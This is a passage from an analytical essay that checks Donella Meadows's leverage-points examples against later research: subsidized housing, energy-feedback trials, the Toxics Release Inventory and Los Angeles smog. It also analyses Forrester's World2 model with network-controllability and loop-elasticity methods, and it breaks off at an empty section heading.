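Meadows supports her ranking mostly with short examples, and four of them are specific enough to compare with later research. She claims that subsidized housing harms cities, that a visible electricity meter cuts consumption by 30 percent, that publishing data on factory emissions cut those emissions by 40 percent, and that decades of strict standards have not made Los Angeles's air clean.

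### Low-income housing

Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969) presents a computer model of a city over 250 years. Meadows uses it to illustrate a leverage point that people push the wrong way. On her reading, Forrester demonstrated that the less subsidized low-income housing a city has, the better off the city is, including its poorer residents.

Forrester relied more on conversations with people who ran Boston than on statistics. *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* quotes his recollection that John Collins, a former mayor, could get almost anyone in politics or business to commit their Wednesday afternoons for a year. Forrester developed the model from those discussions.

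Forrester's model has nine stocks: three kinds of business, three kinds of housing and three groups of residents. Buildings move down from one kind to the next as they age. According to The Harvard Crimson (1971), premium housing becomes worker housing after about 30 years. Worker housing lasts about 50 years before it becomes housing for the "underemployed", Forrester's word for people with few skills and little or no work. The city grows for about a century, until it runs out of land. Its businesses then age and employ fewer people while cheap housing accumulates, so the city ends up with more poor people than it has jobs for.

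Suppose the city adds more cheap housing. Poor people elsewhere find the city more attractive and move in until crowding and unemployment cancel the attraction. Bartelet's *Slum dynamics* identifies the "attractiveness-for-migration multiplier" as the variable that drives this balancing loop. The new housing also drives a reinforcing loop. It occupies land that businesses could have used, so a larger population competes for fewer jobs. Taxes rise to support the newcomers, which discourages more businesses and leaves the city with even less revenue.

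Forrester let the model city stagnate and then tested the urban policies of the time. Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* lists four: jobs for the underemployed, training, subsidies for welfare and education, and low-cost housing. After some short-term improvements, all four left the city worse off. Housing did the most damage, even though Forrester assumed that a higher level of government would pay for it. According to The Harvard Crimson, the programme aimed to house 5 percent of the underemployed each year but averaged 2.5 percent, because land was scarce and workers were leaving the city. The Crimson reports that Forrester preferred the opposite policy, removing 5 percent of the housing for the underemployed each year and giving the cleared land to industry.

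This is much more useful advice than a place on a ranked list, because it specifies an intervention, its direction and size, and a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. But the intervention changes a number, the share of housing that the city builds or removes each year, and at most also a physical stock. One of Meadows's main examples of high leverage therefore comes from the bottom of her own list.

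Critics in the 1970s objected first to the model's boundary. Forrester's city has no suburbs, and the world outside it is an unlimited source of migrants whose circumstances never change. Anyone who leaves the city drops out of the results. For example, a city with 100,000 poor residents and 60,000 jobs they could do has 60 jobs for every 100 of them. If the city demolishes housing and 20,000 of them leave, it has 75 jobs for every 100, even though nobody has found work. If every city did the same, the people who left would have nowhere better to go.

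The critics also questioned how strongly housing attracts migrants. Forrester assumed the strength of this response instead of estimating it from migration records. He also gave the housing programme an effect on attractiveness beyond that of the homes it built, which makes the programme more likely to defeat itself. Babcock (1972), in *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, used a "normalized" version of the model to expose a built-in bias. He also found that the city settles into a different state when the model is altered to fit urban data.

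There was little systematic testing of the *Urban Dynamics* model afterwards. *Urban Dynamics* practitioners later worked on five American places, including Lowell and Boston, but they took a different approach in each and in one case built no formal model. *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension*, a 2020 conference paper, notes that system dynamics researchers have shown little interest in testing the model, and reports results from American and developing-world cities that challenge its boundaries and assumptions. Detroit is hard to reconcile with the model because it has lost well over half its population since 1950 and has a great deal of empty land, so cheap housing can hardly be what keeps businesses out.

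Economists who studied subsidized housing directly found some of the self-defeating behaviour that Forrester predicted. Sinai and Waldfogel (2005), in *Do Low-Income Housing Subsidies Increase the Occupied Housing Stock?*, compared places across the United States and estimated that three subsidized homes displace two that the private market would have provided, so they add only one to the total. Forrester's programme also fell well short of its target, though for a different reason.

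The effects on neighbourhoods fit Forrester's model less well. In *Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?*, Diamond and McQuade (2019) studied developments that received the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, the main American subsidy for building affordable housing since 1986. A new development raised nearby house prices by about 6.5 percent and reduced crime in low-income areas, which were the ones Forrester was worried about, but lowered prices by about 2.5 percent in richer areas with few minority residents. His model cannot produce this difference because it treats the whole city as one place.

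Meadows's evidence is that American cities later tore down many of the big housing projects. At least in Chicago, this seems to have helped the children who lived there. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) compared children whose public housing blocks the city demolished in the 1990s with children in nearby blocks that it left standing. As adults, the displaced children were 9 percent more likely to have a job and earned 16 percent more. But their families received vouchers towards the rent of private homes, so the study compares two forms of subsidized housing, while Forrester advised having less of it. The country did not follow his advice, since the tax credit has financed more than three million homes.

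Meadows wrote of the demolitions that "Forrester was right". The later version of her essay, in Solutions, omits that sentence, and the evidence supports the omission. Forrester was right that a housing programme can partly undo itself, and he was early to doubt the big projects. But none of these studies shows that poorer residents do better when their city has less subsidized housing overall.

### The meter in the front hall

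Meadows's best-known example of an information flow comes from a group of identical houses. Some had the electricity meter in the basement, and others had it in the front hall, where residents could watch it turn. The houses with the meter in the hall used 30 percent less electricity. Meadows liked the story because the visible meter had created a new feedback loop without anyone changing a price or strengthening an existing loop.

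Her book *Thinking in Systems*, published posthumously in 2008, has a longer version of the story. In this version, which Sutton reproduces in *System Surprise*, the houses are in a suburb near Amsterdam, the difference is a third, and it was noticed during the oil embargo and energy crisis of the early 1970s. In an endnote that appears to belong to this passage, Meadows cites no publication and writes only that someone told her the story at a conference in Kollekolle, Denmark, in 1973. The embargo began in October 1973, so if both dates are right, someone noticed the difference, worked out the cause and passed the story on within about ten weeks.

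None of these versions gives the suburb's name or the number of houses. The story has nevertheless been widely retold. Call Centre Helper's *The Simplest Way to Improve Performance*, for example, retells it for call centre managers, "courtesy of" Meadows, but such retellings are not independent evidence.

Small early experiments made a large effect seem possible. Green Building Advisor describes 1970s work in Twin Rivers, New Jersey, which suggested that real-time displays could save 10 to 15 percent, and a Dutch study in which daily feedback cut gas use by 12 percent. Other studies found much smaller savings of 5 percent in 92 homes in Quebec and under 3 percent in a Californian sample.

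Much larger randomized trials came later, when the company Opower began mailing reports to customers of American utilities. Each report compares a household's energy use with that of 100 neighbours whose homes are similar in size and have the same type of heating, and gives tips for saving energy. J-PAL's *Opower* describes how nearly 600,000 households, served by twelve utilities, were randomly assigned to receive the reports or not. Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2009) analysed a trial in Minnesota, and Allcott's 2011 paper of the same title analysed the larger set.

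Other trials more closely resemble the meter in the hall. In *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, Jessoe and Rapson (2014) gave some households in Connecticut a display of their electricity use and raised the price sharply for a few hours at a time. In *Overcoming Salience Bias*, Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues (2018) fitted Swiss showers with a small screen that showed people their water and energy use as they showered.

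| Trial | What households received | Households | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott, Minnesota | Regular letters comparing them with neighbours | 80,000 | 1.9 to 2.0 percent with monthly letters |
| Allcott, twelve utilities | The same kind of letters | 600,000 | 2.0 percent on average |
| Jessoe and Rapson | Brief price rises, with or without a display | 437 | 0 to 7 percent without the display, 8 to 22 percent with it, during the price rises |
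| Tiefenbeck and colleagues | A screen in the shower | 697 | 22 percent of the energy used for showering |

The average effect of the letters is a fifteenth of the effect in Meadows's story, and no large trial has found that information alone cuts a household's total electricity use by close to 30 percent. A letter is a weaker signal than a spinning wheel that people pass many times a day. The shower trial shows that immediate feedback on a single activity can have a large effect, but showering accounts for only part of a household's energy use.

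The effect may also fade. In the Minnesota trial, households that received quarterly letters saved less as the months passed, then more again when the next letter arrived. Edwards (2010), in *Home energy monitors may not cut electricity use*, reports on a Dutch study in which households with monitors saved 7.8 percent in the first four months but did not keep it up over the full 15 months. Savings last longer when letters continue for long enough. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that when households stopped receiving letters after two years, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20 percent a year.

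The first places to try an idea may be unusually well suited to it. Allcott later examined 111 Opower trials and found that the results at the first ten sites overstated the effect at the others. An anecdote that people repeat because the effect was striking is likely to overstate the effect elsewhere too.

The Netherlands has since had something close to a national version of the basement meter. Waag's *Meter reading in 1965* describes smart meters that sit in a closet and have no display unless the household pays extra. The government had expected savings of about 3.5 percent, but a Dutch planning agency found less than 1 percent. This supports the idea behind Meadows's story, since a measurement that nobody looks at can't complete a feedback loop. But even the expected 3.5 percent was only about a ninth of the saving in her suburb.

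The Opower trials also let us compare two of Meadows's ranks on a common scale, which is rarely possible. Allcott calculates that the letters had the same effect as a short-run rise of 11 to 20 percent in the price of electricity. Customers and politicians much prefer a letter to a price rise, so in this case information is the better lever. But a utility can keep raising the price after it has reached the limit on how many letters it can send. If households respond to a large increase as they do to a small one, doubling the price would cut consumption by roughly 7 to 13 percent.

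The Connecticut trial suggests that the two levers also depend on each other. Households with a display responded far more strongly to the same price rises because they could see which appliances were using the electricity. It makes little sense here to ask whether information ranks above prices, since much of the information's value came from making households more responsive to prices.

### Factory emissions

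Meadows's other example of an information flow is the Toxics Release Inventory. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the United States Congress passed a law requiring factories to report their releases of about 300 chemicals each year. The first reports covered 1987, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published them in 1989. Meadows stresses that there were no fines or limits on the emissions, yet they had fallen by 40 percent by 1990. She adds that one chemical company cut its emissions by 90 percent to get off a list of the top ten polluters.

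Meadows's figure of 40 percent looks too high. In the EPA's series, total releases fell by about 35 percent between 1988 and 1992 and about 46 percent between 1988 and 1995. At an even pace, they would have fallen by around 20 percent by 1990. Meadows may have started from 1987, but many companies were estimating their releases for the first time that year, so the EPA prefers 1988 as its baseline.

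The company was probably Monsanto. In 1988, a year before the EPA published its first national figures, its chief executive promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. If this is the right company, the law still had an effect, though not quite the one in the essay, because the company was trying to get ahead of bad publicity and was not yet on a list.

Some of the national reduction took place only on paper. For *Phantom Reductions* (1990), a report for the National Wildlife Federation, Poje and Horowitz contacted factories with some of the largest declines and found that many had only changed how they estimated or reported their releases. Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate a decline. A factory whose use of a chemical falls just below the threshold no longer has to report it, so its recorded releases drop to zero even if it still releases nearly as much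 as before. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts. However, Congress set the main national threshold to fall from 75,000 pounds in 1987 to 25,000 in 1989, which brought in more reports and would have raised the early totals.

Air monitors provide an independent check on the inventory. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared it with concentrations the EPA had measured near the factories. Large reported reductions did not always come with similar reductions in the measured concentrations. For lead and nitric acid, the leading digits of the reported figures also did not follow the pattern that genuine measurements of this kind normally show.

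There is better evidence that publication affected the companies themselves. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the first release lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen furthest later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This is the loop Meadows described, with investors as well as neighbours reading the figures.

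But companies also had other reasons to cut emissions. Some of the chemicals, such as benzene and vinyl chloride, were already subject to federal limits, so Meadows was wrong that there was no law against them. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to regulate 189 hazardous air pollutants, and companies could anticipate this. In 1991 the EPA started a voluntary programme to halve releases of 17 chemicals. The effects of these measures are very hard to separate from the inventory's, because every large factory had to start reporting at about the same time. Nobody had kept comparable national records before, so almost all the evidence of the inventory's effect comes from the inventory itself.

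### Los Angeles air

Meadows writes that parameters "rarely change behavior". One of her examples is Los Angeles, where the air is "less dirty, but it isn't clean" after decades of the world's strictest air pollution standards.

This was already a harsh description of the record when she wrote it. *The Southland's War on Smog* (1997), a history by the region's air quality agency, reports 121 first-stage smog alerts in 1977 and seven in 1996. The agency called these alerts when ozone reached 0.20 parts per million over an hour.

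Longer records show a bigger change. *Multiyear trends in volatile organic compounds in Los Angeles, California* (Warneke, de Gouw and colleagues, 2012) combines five decades of measurements of the vapours from fuel and exhaust that help to form ozone. Between 1960 and 2010 the concentration of these vapours fell by a factor of about 50 while fuel use roughly tripled, so emissions per litre of fuel must have fallen by a factor of about 150.

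The improvement also shows in people's health. Gauderman, Urman and colleagues (*Association of Improved Air Quality with Lung Development in Children*, 2015) measured lung function in 2,120 children in southern California in three periods. The share with abnormally poor lung function at age 15 fell from 7.9 percent in the mid-1990s cohort to 3.6 percent in the cohort that finished in 2011.

Meadows is still right that the air in Los Angeles isn't clean. In recent years the region has exceeded the federal ozone standard on more than 100 days a year. But the system's behaviour did change, in the sense usual in system dynamics of a pattern over time, such as growth, decline or oscillation. Pollution had grown along with traffic, then fell for half a century while traffic kept growing.

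A defender of the ranking could reply that the standards worked by forcing carmakers to develop catalytic converters, which is a change in physical structure or even self-organization. Or they could argue that an enforceable limit is a rule, although Meadows lists standards among the numbers. Both replies are reasonable, but replies like these make the ranking hard to refute.

The fiftyfold fall in Los Angeles over 50 years works out to about 7.5 percent a year, and the 46 percent fall in the Toxics Release Inventory over seven years to about 8 percent a year. The comparison is rough, because the pollutants are different and the Los Angeles figures come from instruments while the inventory's come from the polluters. Even so, it gives no sign that information, six places higher on the list, was a stronger lever than standards, and the standards kept working for much longer.

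### Do deeper interventions have larger effects?

Four examples are too few to show whether the ranking is right in general. Testing it would require classifying many interventions by rank and then comparing their effects. Researchers in sustainability science have done the first step, the classification.

Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, argue that many efforts to make societies sustainable target tangible but weak leverage points. They sort Meadows's twelve leverage points into four groups of three, from "shallow" to "deep": parameters, feedbacks, design and intent. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in a review of food and energy research, used these groups to classify the interventions in 301 empirical papers, almost all from 1990 to 2017. They started with 1,906 papers and kept those that reported or proposed a specific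 action.

| Group | Places on Meadows's list | Share in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Numbers, buffers, physical structure (12 to 10) | 41 percent |
| Feedbacks | Delays, balancing loops, reinforcing loops (9 to 7) | 17 percent |
| Design | Information flows, rules, self-organization (6 to 4) | 37 percent |
| Intent | Goals, paradigms, the power to transcend paradigms (3 to 1) | 5 percent |

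Dorninger and colleagues conclude that researchers neglect deep leverage points, which is clearly true of intent. Design seems to get more attention than one might expect from Meadows's guess that 95 percent of attention goes to numbers, but this is partly because the reviewers coded proposals to produce more knowledge as information flows. These proposals make up the largest part of the design group, and the reviewers admit that scientists are naturally inclined to recommend more research.

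Researchers' training also affects what they study. The review sorts the papers into four scientific approaches. The 52 papers in the engineering group mostly deal with parameters, while the 88 in the sociopolitical group tend to deal with design and intent. The low count for intent may therefore reflect who writes papers about energy and food, as well as how hard it is to run a study in which someone changes a society's goals.

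The review recorded the outcomes that each paper described or hoped for, such as lower emissions or a change in norms, but not how large they were. Lower emissions and more efficient technology came largely from interventions on parameters, while changes in norms and paradigms came mostly from interventions on intent. If anything, this pattern is awkward for the ranking, but it isn't evidence that either kind of intervention is stronger, because each paper naturally reports outcomes related to its subject, such as efficiency in a paper on boilers.

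Researchers in this literature argue for deeper interventions for much the same reason as Meadows, which is that a system's deeper characteristics limit how far anyone can change the shallower ones. Dorninger and colleagues give the example of efficient technology, where the savings can lead people to use more of it, so that total consumption doesn't fall as long as the economy still aims at growth. This is plausible, but they also acknowledge that changing parameters may be vital, and that new values do not always lead to better outcomes, since people who care about the environment often fail to act on that concern.

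Even if goals limit what parameters can do, it does not follow that changing a goal has a larger effect per unit of effort than changing a parameter. The review's classification cannot test this claim because it assumes it. The review sorts interventions "according to their potential for system wide change" and gets that potential from the ranking.

Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, finds it surprising that nobody had formally critiqued or validated Meadows's list despite its thousands of citations. He also points out that leverage depends on who is acting. A policymaker can change a rule much more easily than a student activist can, so the best place for one to intervene may be useless to the other. A single ranking for everyone could therefore be wrong even if it put the average effects in the right order.

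A fair test would compare interventions of different ranks in the same kind of system, using the same outcome and a common measure of cost. Researchers would also have to assign the ranks before they knew the results, so that they couldn't reclassify a successful standard as a rule. Energy use would be a good place to start, because utilities already run randomized trials with hundreds of thousands of households and could compare letters, displays, prices and rules directly. Goals and paradigms would be much harder to include, because researchers can't randomly assign worldviews.

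## Forrester's world model, analysed by both methods

Forrester published World2, a computer model of the whole world, in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. Meadows took one of her main examples of a leverage point from the model, and in 2017 two researchers counted its driver nodes, so the two methods can be compared on the same equations.

### Five stocks and their loops

Forrester built the model for a July 1970 conference of the Club of Rome, a private group of about 50 people worried about global trends. Wolfram's *World2*, a later version for simulation software, lists the model's five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital that goes to agriculture. The model calculates everything else from these five and a set of fixed numbers.

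Most flows are a normal rate times one or more multipliers. Births per year, for instance, are 4 percent of the population times separate multipliers for food, material living standards, crowding and pollution. Each multiplier is about 1 under normal conditions, and Forrester drew a curve to show how it changes as conditions do. The food multiplier for births rises from zero when there is no food to 2 when food per person is four times normal.

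Capital drives the main reinforcing loop. More capital per person raises living standards, which raises investment, which adds to capital. Population drives another, since more people have more children. Several balancing loops oppose this growth. Industry uses up resources, and scarcer resources make capital less productive. People and industry produce pollution, which reduces births and food and increases deaths. A larger population also crowds the land and leaves less food for each person.

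One of the balancing loops can fail because nature takes longer to absorb pollution as it accumulates. In the tables that WorldDynamics, an open-source software package, gives for the model, absorption takes 2.5 years when pollution is ten times its 1970 level, 5 years at 20 times and 20 years at 60 times. The amount absorbed each year is the stock of pollution divided by this time. If one unit is the 1970 level, nature absorbs 4 units a year in the first two cases but only 3 in the last. If industry keeps producing more than 4 units a year, pollution rises until it has killed enough people or stopped enough industry to bring production down.

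### Slower growth as the lever

In the standard run described in Forrester's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), a shortage of resources stops industrial growth. The quality of life peaks in the 1950s, and population stops rising around 2020 and then gradually declines. The real population has continued to grow since 2020.

Forrester then changed some of the model's numbers from 1970 onwards. He reports most of these runs in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*.

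| Change in 1970 | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Resource use 75 percent lower | A pollution crisis, in which population falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years |
| Normal investment 20 percent higher | A pollution crisis |
| Normal investment 20 percent higher and normal birth rate 50 percent lower | The quality of life rises for 30 years, then a pollution crisis at about the same date |
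| Normal investment 40 percent lower, birth rate 50 percent lower, pollution 50 percent lower, food production 20 percent lower | Population stabilizes and the quality of life rises by about 50 percent |

Saving resources made things worse because it removed one limit and let growth continue until it reached another. Birth control left a smaller population with more food and a higher standard of living, which raised births again and partly offset its effect. Forrester concluded that the rate of capital investment was a "sensitive control point" and that governments were pushing it in the wrong direction. He admitted that, without years of argument, few people would discover or accept that investment should be cut.

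Meadows's essay draws the same lesson from World2. She names population and economic growth as the leverage point and says the world's leaders push it in the wrong direction. Her agreement is not independent evidence, since she was lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which came out of the follow-up project to World2.

As with *Urban Dynamics*, the advice is specific but depends on relationships that Forrester did not estimate from statistics. He thought people already had enough information about the parts of such systems and lacked only the ability to work out the consequences.

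### Where the 34 drivers come from

Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, wanted a quicker way than trial and error to find levers in large models. They turned World2 into a network of 64 nodes and 93 links, leaving out the variables that hold Forrester's curves, and ran the matching method on it. The network needed 34 drivers, or 53 percent of its nodes.

Many networks have several equally small sets of drivers, so Schoenenberger and Tanase also classified each node as critical if it appears in every set, intermittent if it appears in some and redundant if it appears in none. All 20 critical nodes were parameters, almost all of the 18 intermittent nodes were multipliers, and the 26 redundant nodes included every stock and every flow.

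These results follow from the way Forrester wrote the model. No arrow in the model points to a parameter, so every parameter counts as a driver by construction, as Schoenenberger and Tanase acknowledge. The other 14 drivers arise because four ratios, which measure crowding, food, living standards and pollution, together feed all 18 intermittent nodes. Each ratio can match only one node, which leaves 14 unmatched.

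The number of drivers depends on how the model is written. For example, land area and normal population density appear in the equations only as a product. If Forrester had entered that product as a single number, the model would behave identically but need 33 drivers. Five of the 20 parameters are the starting values of the stocks in 1900, which no government can change now.

Schoenenberger and Tanase then calculated each node's control centrality and divided it by 64. The scores range from 0.02 to 0.44, which corresponds to controlling between 1 and 28 dimensions. Only four nodes score below 0.1, and nearly all the others control between 24 and 28 dimensions. The measure therefore identifies four nodes that control almost nothing but does little to distinguish among the rest.

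Seven nodes share the top score of 0.44:

- the normal rates of capital investment and capital depreciation
- the normal rate of resource use
- land area and normal population density
- the multipliers for capital investment and resource use

These seven nodes amount to only four separate levers. Investment is population times the normal rate times the multiplier, so raising the rate by 10 percent has the same effect as raising the multiplier by 10 percent. The same is true of the two nodes for resource use and the two for land.

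The paper's appendix appears to list normal population density at 0.38, but the correct figure must be 0.44. Land area and normal density are both inputs only to the crowding ratio, so they must have the same score. Crowding alone controls 27 dimensions, and a parameter that feeds into it adds one more, which makes 28, or 0.44.

### The ten percent test

Schoenenberger and Tanase tested whether high scorers matter more. They picked four of the top seven at random, took the four lowest scorers, and raised each of the eight by 10 percent in a separate simulation, judging the effect on the five stocks by eye. All four high scorers visibly changed the path of population, while the four low scorers had no visible effect on any stock.

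The second half of this result was certain in advance, because none of the four nodes can affect population. The lowest scorer is the quality of life, which is there for the modeller to read, and no equation in World2 uses it. The other three are a parameter and two multipliers that feed only into the quality of life.

A harder test would compare nodes with high and middling scores. The tables in World2 are enough to calculate the immediate effects of one such pair, land area (0.44) and the food coefficient (0.39), which scales food production. The calculation below starts from normal conditions, in which crowding and food both equal 1.

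| Change | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Land area up 10 percent | +8 percent | −16 percent |
| Food coefficient up 10 percent | +6 percent | −12 percent |
| Land area down 10 percent | −6 percent | +9 percent |
| Food coefficient down 10 percent | −10 percent | +16 percent |

Land has the larger effect when both numbers rise, and food has the larger effect when both fall. This is because one of Forrester's curves bends, so relieving crowding increases food much more than extra crowding reduces it. No score based on wiring could reflect this, because the wiring is the same whether the numbers rise or fall.

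Forrester's runs also suggest that the middling scores are uninformative. He changed four numbers to stabilize the modelled world, and their scores are 0.44 for investment, 0.41 for births, 0.41 for pollution and 0.39 for food.

Schoenenberger and Tanase propose the method as a first screening of large models and call their test basic. They say that the method does not show how, or by how much, to change a node, and that the change required might be too large to be feasible. The method correctly eliminated four nodes, but a modeller could have eliminated them by checking which variables have a path to population.

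### Variables that are not states

A more basic problem is that most of the 64 nodes are not states. Li points out that in control theory, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second's rate of change, whereas in a system dynamics diagram it often means that the first determines the second's value immediately. Only the stocks are states. The other variables, which modellers call auxiliaries, are intermediate steps in calculating how the stocks affect each other.

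Li illustrates the difference between stocks and auxiliaries with three variables, where the first affects the second and both affect the third. If all three are stocks, a single input to the first can bring them to any combination of levels. If they are auxiliaries, the second and third are always fixed multiples of the first, so no input can change their proportions.

World2's crowding ratio is population divided by the number of people the land holds at normal density. Schoenenberger and Tanase test for control in a 64-dimensional space that includes states where the population is four billion, land and normal density are unchanged, and crowding is close to zero. The model's equations rule out such states. They also rule out the top score of 28 dimensions, because a model with five stocks can move in only five dimensions.

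The count of 34 drivers is still a kind of upper limit. Li argues that if a diagram passes the structural test with every auxiliary treated as a stock, the original model passes too. Treating auxiliaries as stocks can therefore make a model look harder to control than it is, but not easier.

### A recount with five stocks

The following count is derived from World2's equations and is not a published result. It comes from tracing each stock's rate-of-change equation back through the auxiliaries to see which of the five stocks affect it.

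| Rate of change of | Population | Capital | Resources | Pollution | Agricultural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pollution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agricultural share | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every stock affects its own rate of change, so the five links from stocks to themselves form a complete matching and there is no dilation. Population directly affects all the other stocks, and each of them affects population, so an input at any one stock reaches all the others. A single input at any stock is therefore enough for structural controllability, compared with the 34 inputs needed in the larger network. All five stocks have the maximum control centrality of 5.

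The list of equations in WorldDynamics appears to contain a misprint in the line for new capital, where the food multiplier for births replaces the investment multiplier. Taken literally, that line would make capital depend on pollution instead of resources, but the answer would still be one input.

The recount relies on the structural test, which assumes that the strengths of the links can vary independently, but in World2 several links run through the same ratio. To be sure that the strengths do not cancel, someone would have to calculate them at a particular date and apply Kalman's test.

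It is also unclear what the input would be. By Li's test for telling inputs from parameters, World2 has no useful inputs, because the effect of any fixed number on a stock depends on the stocks themselves. The normal investment rate, for example, is multiplied by population. Close to a given state, however, a small change in a parameter has nearly the same effect as an input. A government that varied the investment rate over time would be using it as an input to capital, and in principle that one number could steer all five stocks over a small range.

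Over a larger range this is clearly false. Resources have an outflow and no inflow, so a policy can deplete them more slowly than the standard run does but cannot replenish them. The births multipliers have maximum values of 2, 1.2, 1.05 and 1.02, so births cannot exceed about 10 percent of the population a year, whatever happens to the other stocks.

### Should a social model be controllable?

Li regards such limits as a virtue. Engineers want a machine to be fully controllable because any part they cannot control is a danger, but a model of a society should be able to follow only paths that the society could follow. Critics often complain that modellers can get any result they like by adjusting parameters. A model that can reach every state explains nothing, so Li thinks a good social model should have few inputs, each with limited effects.

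The complaint about adjusting parameters is fair, but it concerns the modeller's freedom, while controllability concerns what people inside the system can do. A model could be fully controllable with every number firmly estimated from data, or impossible to control with dozens of guesses in it. How far people can steer a society is an empirical question, but a modeller who prefers uncontrollable models could decide the answer in advance by capping the curves.

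However, limits on control make a model easier to refute. World2 implies that no policy can reverse the depletion of resources. A large and lasting increase in the resources the world can usefully extract would count against that claim.

### Wiring without dynamics

In World2, the number of drivers is 34 or 1 depending on whether the analyst draws the auxiliaries and the links from nodes to themselves (self-links), which shows why the critics of structural controllability distrust such counts. The recount with five stocks supports Cowan and colleagues' objection about self-links. If all 64 nodes in the larger network had self-links, one signal would be enough there too, but it would have to connect directly to all 20 parameters because no other node affects them.

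In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2016) tested the idea on networks whose nodes are either on or off. They kept the wiring fixed and varied the rules for how each node responds to its neighbours. They also examined three established models of biological regulation, in fruit flies, yeast and a flowering plant. Methods that used only the wiring sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how many variables need to be controlled, and often picked the wrong ones. A wiring diagram may show two links into a node that in practice responds to only one of them.

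In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) studied networks of plants and their pollinators, and one gene network, after a simulated collapse. They ranked each node by how well intervening there helped the system recover, and compared this with how often the node appears in a smallest set of drivers. The two rankings ran in opposite directions, with well-connected nodes best for recovery and poorly connected ones more likely to be drivers.

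Defenders of linear methods can partly answer Jiang and Lai's results with a theorem. If a system's linear approximation at an equilibrium is controllable, the nonlinear system is also controllable for small enough movements around that equilibrium. The results do not contradict this, because recovery from a collapse is a large movement and appearing in a set of drivers does not measure influence. But the theorem is little help with World2, because the model grows through the twentieth century, far from any equilibrium, and its pollution loop can fail at high levels.

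*Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (Zañudo, Yang and Albert, 2017) offers a different reply, a structural method designed for nonlinear systems. The method aims only to move a system into one of its own long-run patterns of behaviour. This requires overriding any nodes that nothing else affects and enough others to break every feedback loop. In the five-stock diagram, even if self-links are ignored, that means overriding at least three stocks: population and two of capital, resources and agricultural share. Li doubts that the method applies to system dynamics models in general, because their loops mix stocks with auxiliaries and with curves that have upper and lower limits.

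Forrester himself wrote that nobody can predict World2's behaviour by studying its diagram, or even its equations, and that only simulation reveals it.

### Linking loops to behaviour

System dynamicists have their own method, eigenvalue elasticity analysis, for finding which loops matter. The analyst approximates the model with linear equations at one moment and calculates their eigenvalues, which show how fast each of the system's natural patterns of movement grows, fades or oscillates. The analyst then calculates the elasticity, which is the percentage by which an eigenvalue changes when a loop's gain rises by 1 percent.

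Capital in World2 gives a simple example if we hold the other four stocks at their normal levels. Wolfram lists a normal investment rate of 0.05 and a normal depreciation rate of 0.025. When capital is slightly above normal, each extra unit per person raises the investment multiplier by 0.8. A small surplus of capital therefore raises yearly investment by 4 percent of the surplus (0.05 × 0.8) and loses 2.5 percent to depreciation, so it grows at 1.5 percent a year, which is the eigenvalue.

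If the gain of the investment loop rises by 1 percent, the 4 percent becomes 4.04 and the growth rate rises from 1.5 to 1.54 percent. That is an increase of about 2.7 percent, so the loop's elasticity is 2.7. The depreciation loop's elasticity is −1.7. The two normal rates have the same control centrality, but the elasticities show that the loops work in opposite directions and that the investment loop is stronger.

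The balance between these loops changes as the world gets richer, because the investment curve flattens. Once living standards pass three times normal, an extra unit of capital raises the multiplier by only 0.4. A surplus then attracts 2 percent in new investment but loses 2.5 percent, so it shrinks. The links between the variables stay the same, and so does the control centrality.

The method requires a complete set of equations and numbers, and its results hold only near the moment for which the analyst calculates them. Large models also have so many overlapping loops that analysts must choose which to study. *LoopX* (Schoenberg, 2019) describes a tool for people without specialist training. At every step of a simulation, the tool calculates how much each loop contributes to the changes in the stocks, and it treats a loop as dominant when that loop contributes more than half. Schoenenberger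 and Tanase agree that such methods give a finer analysis than theirs, but their own also works on diagrams without equations.

### The normal investment rate

Meadows's approach and the network method both point to one number in World2, the normal rate of capital investment. It shares the top score for control centrality, and it sets the gain of the reinforcing loop that Forrester wanted to slow. When Schoenenberger and Tanase raised it by 10 percent, the population curve changed in shape as well as height. Instead of overshooting and declining, population rose and fell in waves that gradually died down. One likely reason is that growth was now limited mainly by pollution, which eventually clears, rather than by scarce resources, which are never replenished.

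A 10 percent change can have this much effect because depreciation offsets half of investment. Under normal conditions, investment adds 5 percent to capital each year and depreciation removes 2.5 percent. Raising investment by 10 percent, to 5.5 percent of capital, increases net growth by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3 percent. A 10 percent rise in the depreciation rate would reduce net growth by only a tenth.

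The normal investment rate could rank twelfth on Meadows's list, as a number, or seventh, as the gain around a reinforcing loop. Her exception for parameters that set off something higher on the list covers this case, but an analyst has to know the model's loops to see that it applies. Finding the rate with the network method required no knowledge of the loops, though six other nodes got the same score. Forrester had to run the model to learn that the rate should go down, because neither the list nor the score could show this.

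## The Humber bio-based economy: a stakeholder map tested for control

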